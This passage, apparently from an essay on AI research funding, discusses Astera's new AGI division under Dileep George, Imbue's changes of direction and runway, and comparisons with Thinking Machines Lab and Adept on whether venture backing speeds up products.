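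By 2026 Astera was putting far more money into its own AI research. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced that George, a researcher from Google DeepMind, would lead the institute's work on artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a human. George had earlier worked at Vicarious and Numenta, two companies that took ideas for AI from the brain. His division works alongside a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, and Astera has committed more than $1 billion to the effort over ten years. That averages over $100 million a year, more than Astera's total charitable spending in 2024.

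McCaleb's reasons are close to the ones Generally Intelligent gave in 2022. He wrote that current systems cannot learn continuously as people do and need huge amounts of data where a person needs a few examples. He also wrote that commercial money concentrates on enlarging one kind of model, the transformer, and leaves other approaches unexplored. Imbue had moved from the simulated worlds of Avalon to transformers in 2023, and then to tools that use other companies' models. If McCaleb still wanted the kind of research that Generally Intelligent had first proposed, he needed someone other than Imbue to do it.

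There is no evidence that Astera started its own program because it was disappointed in Imbue. Astera already employed researchers, and McCaleb had backed Imbue's 2023 change of direction. Astera's announcement of George's appointment, its two pages on investing, and McCaleb and Chou's February 2026 account of the foundation's priorities do not mention Imbue. In the February account, McCaleb and Chou write that Astera's research divisions are to run "semi-independently like start-ups", with money from the foundation and leaders who have the authority of a chief executive, which suggests that McCaleb now prefers this arrangement. It offers researchers much of what Imbue's founders said they wanted from a nonprofit investor, without any need to produce a return.

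### Would venture investors have forced products sooner?

Venture investors have since shown, on a much larger scale, that a company with no product can raise money without a charity behind it. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in February 2025, raised about $2 billion that July, before it had anything to sell, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Imbue could not necessarily have done the same, because Murati was far better known than Qiu or Albrecht and investors were even keener on AI in 2025 than in 2023.

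Thinking Machines Lab released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models, at the beginning of October 2025, within days of Sculptor's launch. Tinker came about three months after the company's funding round, while Sculptor came two years after Imbue's Series B. This is what one would expect if venture money shortens the wait for a product, but it is only one pair of companies, and Murati may have wanted an early product regardless of her investors. Thinking Machines Lab has not looked like a failed experiment since Tinker's release. Shen (2026), in *Will a new focus help Chinese AI labs challenge Thinking Machines Lab?*, reports that two Chinese laboratories, Yoolee AI and InfiX.ai, are targeting the company and hope to compete on cost, privacy and industry-specific systems.

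Adept, which The Stack counted among Imbue's peers in 2023, is a closer match in time and purpose. It also wanted to build agents on its own models, and it raised $350 million that March, mostly from conventional investors. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues and licensed its technology. Adept had found that it would need to raise still more money to train its own models. Imbue avoided that problem by no longer competing to build ever larger models, and it remains independent.

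The size of Imbue's round may explain its freedom as well as the identity of its lead investor does. Imbue raised $212 million in 2023, and if it paid the full $150 million for the cluster, it had $62 million left. With a staff of 30 and other spending of $500,000 a year per employee, it would spend $15 million a year, and the money would last about four years, until late 2027. On those assumptions, Imbue has not yet needed to raise more money. A venture firm that had invested the same amount could have complained about the lack of revenue, but could not have threatened to withhold a round that Imbue wasn't trying to raise.

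Having a nonprofit investor did not protect Imbue from commercial pressure either. By Albrecht's account, the company rushed out a product in 2025 because of its competitors and its own doubts, without its board having to demand one. Imbue's choices in January 2026 are better evidence that Astera was patient. Imbue then had a product with regular users, and most venture investors would have wanted it to concentrate on that product and start charging. Instead, the founders spread a staff of about 30 across a range of free projects. Astera either did not object or lacked the power to stop them.
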